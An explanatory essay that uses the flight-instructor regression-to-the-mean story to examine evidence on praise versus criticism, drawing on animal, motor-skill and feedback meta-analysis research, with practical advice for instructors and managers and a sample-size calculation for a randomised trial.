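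These experiments did not involve praise, punishment or regression, so they don't test the perverse feedback claim directly, but they do suggest a second way the instructor could have gone wrong. If an outcome density effect operates in flight training, the instructor's conclusion would depend heavily on what he counts as success. Counting improvements would make shouting look more effective, because of regression. Praise could look more effective if he counted acceptable landings instead, at least if his cadets were strong, because he would see many good landings after praising them and might attribute those landings to the praise.

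## Does the story show that praise works better, and what should instructors and managers do?

The story does not show that praise works better than criticism. Regression to the mean undermines the instructor's evidence that shouting works, but Kahneman needed other evidence to conclude that praise works better.

Tversky and Kahneman blurred this point in their 1974 article. In a passage quoted by Decision Science News, a blog on decision research, they called the instructors' conclusion "unwarranted" because of regression, and then "erroneous and potentially harmful". Calling it erroneous required separate evidence about reward and punishment, and they offered only "accepted psychological doctrine" there. Kahneman later cited research on animals and people.

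### How sound was the doctrine?

Not all psychologists in the 1960s accepted that reward works better than punishment. In April 1963, probably within a few years of Kahneman's talk, Richard Solomon of the University of Pennsylvania used a presidential address to attack the "legend" that punishment is ineffective. In the printed version, *Punishment* (1964), he traced the legend to Edward Thorndike's 1931 work and criticised B. F. Skinner, the best-known advocate of positive reinforcement, for maintaining that punishment suppresses behaviour only temporarily. He admired the kindness behind Skinner's view but called its scientific basis "shabby". As early as 1927, experimenters had found that rats learned a discrimination faster and more stably when they received a shock for wrong responses than when they received only a reward for right ones.

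Solomon quoted Skinner's explanation that teachers punish because threats bring immediate results, while positive reinforcement has "deferred, though more powerful, effects". If Skinner was right about the immediate results, shouting may have caused some of the improvement the flight instructor saw, even if the effect didn't last.

Solomon listed a dozen conditions that influence the effect of punishment, including its intensity, its timing and whether the animal has another way to get what it wants. In one experiment, rats learned a route to food, and the experimenters then punished them for taking it. Once the rats had a new route to food, they never took the old one again. Solomon thought that people still knew too little about punishment to choose sensibly between the rival doctrines.

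Most of this research concerned stopping an animal from doing something, whereas a cadet who flies a bad loop has to keep flying loops and get better at them. A rat shocked in one arm of a maze learns which way not to go, but a cadet who hears a scream in the earphone may learn only that the instructor is angry. The animal research of the time was therefore a weak basis for Kahneman's advice, and would have been an equally weak basis for the instructor's.

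### Reward and punishment in learning a physical skill

Later experiments on people learning physical skills are closer to flying, though the experimenters usually paid or fined the learners instead of praising or scolding them. In *The effects of reward and punishment on the performance of ping-pong ball bouncing*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 48 novices to three groups of 16 and taught them to bounce a ball on alternate sides of a paddle for up to 30 seconds. On three consecutive days, everyone took a test, made five training attempts and took the test again.

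During training, the reward group earned between 5 and 20 points per attempt, depending on the number of bounces. The punishment group lost up to 20 points per attempt, and avoided a loss only with more than 40 bounces. Ten points were worth one yuan. The control group neither won nor lost money during training, and no group did in the tests. All three groups heard their scores after every attempt. The table gives the average number of bounces with the right hand, the hand they trained.

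| Stage | Reward | Punishment | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, test before training | 11.3 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Day 1, training | 9.0 | 13.9 | 9.0 |
| Day 1, test after training | 26.8 | 17.4 | 19.3 |
| Day 2, test before training | 29.6 | 17.8 | 30.1 |
| Day 2, training | 19.8 | 19.4 | 14.5 |
| Day 2, test after training | 52.9 | 22.1 | 32.1 |
| Day 3, test before training | 52.3 | 24.3 | 40.6 |
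| Day 3, training | 32.1 | 23.0 | 19.8 |
| Day 3, test after training | 75.9 | 25.9 | 46.1 |

In training, the punishment group led on the first day and the reward group on the third, but on the third day only the gap between the reward and control groups was statistically significant. The tests support reward more strongly, because the reward group was significantly ahead of the punishment group in both tests on the third day, including the one before training, when nobody had won or lost any money since the day before.

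The overnight results were less favourable to reward. Between the end of the first day and the start of the second, the control group gained 10.8 bounces without any practice. The reward group gained 2.9 and the punishment group 0.4, and neither gain differed significantly from zero. The reward group had the highest average at the end of the first day, but it started the second day level with the control group, which had received neither reward nor punishment.

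The two groups' incentives were unequal, because going from 10 bounces to 11 saved a member of the punishment group 10 points but earned a member of the reward group only 5. Participants averaged about 10 bounces on the first day, so the punishment group may have tried harder because more money was at stake. The control group's results are also odd. It averaged 40.6 bounces just before training on the third day, 19.8 during it and 46.1 just after it, although its task never changed. With 16 people per group, the experiment is better evidence that the ranking can reverse in three days than of how much reward helps.

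Adkins, Gary and Lee (2021), in *Interactive effects of incentive value and valence on the performance of discrete action sequences*, found a different drawback of reward. Each of their 93 participants learned three sequences of eight key presses. One group could earn $5, $10 or $30 depending on the sequence, another could lose the same amounts, and a control group practised without incentives. The largest rewards produced the best performance in training, but when everyone returned the next day to perform without money, speed fell most on the sequences that had carried those rewards. The punishment group did not show this pattern. Adkins and colleagues could not tell whether people had lost some skill or were trying less hard without the $30 reward. Although speed fell relative to training, people still performed the higher-stakes sequences faster than the lower-stakes ones on the second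 day.

Neither experiment tests Kahneman's advice directly, because an instructor's praise is different from $30. But both point to a problem with how the instructor judged his comments by the very next attempt, which is separate from regression. Even with a perfect comparison group, someone who stopped watching the ball-bouncers after the first day's training would have recommended fines.

### What feedback does on average

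Praise and criticism are forms of feedback, which has a much larger research literature. Researchers usually report the effect of feedback as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If marks have a standard deviation of 10, like those of the cadet who averages 70, a *d* of 0.4 is a difference of 4 points.

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effects from 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, but more than a third of the interventions made it worse. Whether the feedback was positive or negative did not explain this variation, though it should have explained much of it if praise reliably helped and criticism reliably harmed. The finding fits poorly with both Kahneman's general rule that praise works better and the instructor's rule that criticism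 does.

In *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, a more recent analysis of research on students, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) combined 994 effects from 435 studies. The average effect was 0.48 after they removed extreme values, and 17% of all the effects were negative. The average may be somewhat too high because researchers seem less likely to publish disappointing results. Effects averaged 0.49 in journal articles and 0.36 in dissertations.

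The average also depended on study design. It was 0.42 in studies with a control group and 0.63 in those that only compared students before and after feedback. Students learn between tests anyway, which inflates the second figure. Regression to the mean would have inflated it further where researchers had picked students for their poor results.

The largest differences were between kinds of feedback:

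| Kind of feedback | Number of effects | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment, with little information | 39 | 0.24 |
| Correction: right or wrong, and the right answer | 238 | 0.46 |
| High-information feedback, which also helps students monitor their own learning | 42 | 0.99 |

On the cadet's scale, these averages equal about 2, 5 and 10 points. They come from different studies with different students and tasks, so a teacher who switched from praise to detailed explanation might not see a gain of 8 points. Wisniewski and colleagues also put reward and punishment in the same category, so their figures cannot show which of the two works better.

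The results are less clear for physical skills at school. *Effects of Feedback on Students' Motor Skill Learning in Physical Education*, a systematic review, covers seven comparisons of individual information with praise or simple correction, in skills such as volleyball and cup-stacking. Information worked better in four, and the other three found no significant difference. Adding information to praise worked better than praise alone in two of three studies, so an instructor can be both pleasant and informative.

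Information may matter so much partly because people use praise and criticism to convey it. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe a dog whose owner wants it to follow a garden path to the house and gives it a biscuit for each step in the right direction. The dog will reach the house if it takes the biscuits as a message about the route, but if it only wants biscuits, it will do better to walk back and forth along the path, earning more each time it goes forward again.

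In three sets of experiments, Ho and colleagues had people train virtual dogs and learning algorithms. People strongly tended to give rewards that made sense as messages but could lead a reward-seeking learner to repeat the same loop of actions. A trainer trying to reinforce behaviour would notice the problem and change the rewards. The experiments studied how people teach, so they don't show that pupils learn more from such messages.

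If instructors use praise in this way, research on pigeons working for grain might not show how it affects cadets. The instructor who told Kahneman that reinforcement might be good for the birds may have been partly right to distinguish them from cadets. Luck can also make the praise inaccurate. A cadet who scores 85 thanks to still air and hears that his loop was excellent may conclude that his technique was right and keep a fault that the calm conditions hid.

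### What an instructor can do

An instructor can reduce the part that luck plays in his judgments by waiting for several attempts. In the class that averages 70, with a correlation of 0.5, a single 90 pointed to about 80 next time. A cadet who averages 90 over four attempts can expect about 86. If each attempt consists of lasting skill plus fresh luck, the proportion of a cadet's lead that he keeps after *k* attempts is

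kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This comes to 0.8 for four attempts and 0.9 for nine. The attempts should be on different days, because four loops on the same afternoon share some of the same luck.

While waiting for enough marks to average, an instructor can still tell a cadet that he relaxed the stick too early over the top of the loop, and what to do instead. This is more useful than "terrible", and its effect is easier to check. The cadet's next mark will probably be higher after any comment on a bad loop, so one higher mark is weak evidence that the correction worked. But if he made the same error on eight of the ten loops before the correction and on two of the ten after it, luck is a much less likely explanation, though ordinary practice may account for some of the improvement.

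For the same reason, an instructor should not give up praise because a worse loop followed it, or reprimand more because a better loop followed a reprimand. The evidence does not show that harshness teaches better, so the instructor may as well consider that people don't enjoy being screamed at.

### A manager after a bad quarter

Suppose that a sales team has just had its worst quarter in two years and the manager reprimands the staff. If nothing about the team or its market has changed, and each quarter's luck is independent, the next quarter has an 8 in 9 chance of being better. Each of the nine quarters is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the new one is worse than the previous eight is 1 in 9. The manager will therefore usually see an improvement, whatever he says to the staff.

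Management researchers have recognised this mistake for decades. In 1987, Notz, Boschman and Tax published a chapter called *Reinforcing Punishment and Extinguishing Reward*, whose subtitle warned of the folly of "OBM without SPC". OBM is organisational behaviour management, the use of reinforcement at work, and SPC is statistical process control, in which managers chart results over time to tell real change from ordinary variation.

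*Punishment Paradox in Management* (2016) attributes the overuse of punishment partly to small samples and partly to "insufficient exploration", meaning that managers do not try the alternatives often enough to learn how they work. A manager who reprimands the staff after every bad quarter is in the same position as the participants in Schaffner's study who reprimanded every late arrival.

Data from one company appear to show that rewards work better than penalties. Rotman School of Management's *Research shows subjective rewards work, penalties don’t* describes more than two years of records from a Chinese manufacturer that scored its departments every month. Managers could override the scores by giving bonuses to departments that had not come first or docking the pay of departments that had not come last. Performance rose after the discretionary bonuses and fell after the discretionary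 penalties, the reverse of what the flight instructor saw.

This is some evidence in favor of reward, but the managers did not hand out bonuses at random. They may have given them to departments they knew were better than an unlucky month suggested, and penalties to departments that had been lucky. Regression would then have raised the first group's scores and lowered the second's even if the money had no effect.

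A comparison group can protect a manager from this kind of mistake. Linder (2016), in *Moving the mean with feedback*, retells the flight instructors story for doctors and describes a randomised trial in 47 American primary care practices. Each month, doctors in one group learned how often they had prescribed antibiotics to patients who did not need them, and whether they were a "Top Performer". Their rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 20% to 4%. The rate also fell in the control practices, from 24% to 13%, which Linder attributes largely to doctors knowing that researchers were watching them. Without the control group, a manager might have credited the feedback with the whole 16-point fall, although the rate fell 11 points in practices that did not receive it.

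Most managers cannot run a trial over one bad quarter, but they can chart the previous quarters before they say anything. If the bad result lies within the usual range, it is most useful to ask what would raise the team's average, rather than what went wrong that quarter. If it lies far outside that range, or if several poor quarters come in a row, something has probably changed, and the manager should find out what it is and whether the staff can control it. Linder recommends regular feedback to individuals about things they can change, so a manager following that advice would not reprimand a whole team for a falling market.

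### How to test praise and criticism properly

A flight school could test whether its comments help by withholding them at random. With the cadet who averages 70 and whose attempts are independent, the instructor would open a sealed envelope after every score above 80 and find an instruction either to praise the cadet or to say nothing. After a score below 60, he would open one with an instruction either to criticize the cadet or to say nothing. For safety, he would always explain dangerous errors and withhold only the scolding.

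The attempts followed by silence are the comparison group that the instructor in the story lacked. If praise adds 3 points, the number of attempts that the school needs in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / effect² = 2 × 7.84 × 100 / 9 ≈ 175

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Testing praise therefore takes about 350 very good attempts. Only about 16% of the cadet's attempts score above 80, so the school would have to grade about 2,200 attempts. These would also include enough bad attempts to test criticism. At ten manoeuvres a day, the trial would last 220 flying days. If praise added only 2.4 points, in line with the effect size of 0.24 that Wisniewski and colleagues found for reward and punishment, each group would need about 273 attempts.

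Finding out whether praise helps *more* than criticism is harder still, because the school would have to compare two differences, each with its own random error. To detect a 3-point gap between the effects of praise and criticism, it would need about 350 attempts in each of the four groups, which would take some 4,400 graded attempts.

An instructor's impressions cannot replace these numbers. Suppose he accurately remembers 20 superb loops that he praised and 20 that he didn't. Even if praise really adds 3 points, there is about a one in six chance that the attempts that followed praise were worse on average than those that followed silence.

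A real school would also have to allow for comments that affect more than one attempt. Praise in the morning may still affect a cadet in the afternoon, when the instructor has been assigned to keep quiet, and this would make the two groups more alike. The school could avoid this by assigning each cadet, instead of each attempt, to one kind of feedback. An examiner who doesn't know which feedback the cadets received could then test their flying some weeks later. This would measure what they had learned rather than a brief burst of effort.

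Such a trial would need many cadets, however, because each would count only once. A short pilot could lead a school to recruit too few. In *Improvements to visual working memory performance with practice and feedback*, a study of a memory task, the difference between people with and without feedback shrank once everyone had practised. If the same happened in flight training, a trial lasting a whole course would need more cadets to detect the effect than the pilot suggested.
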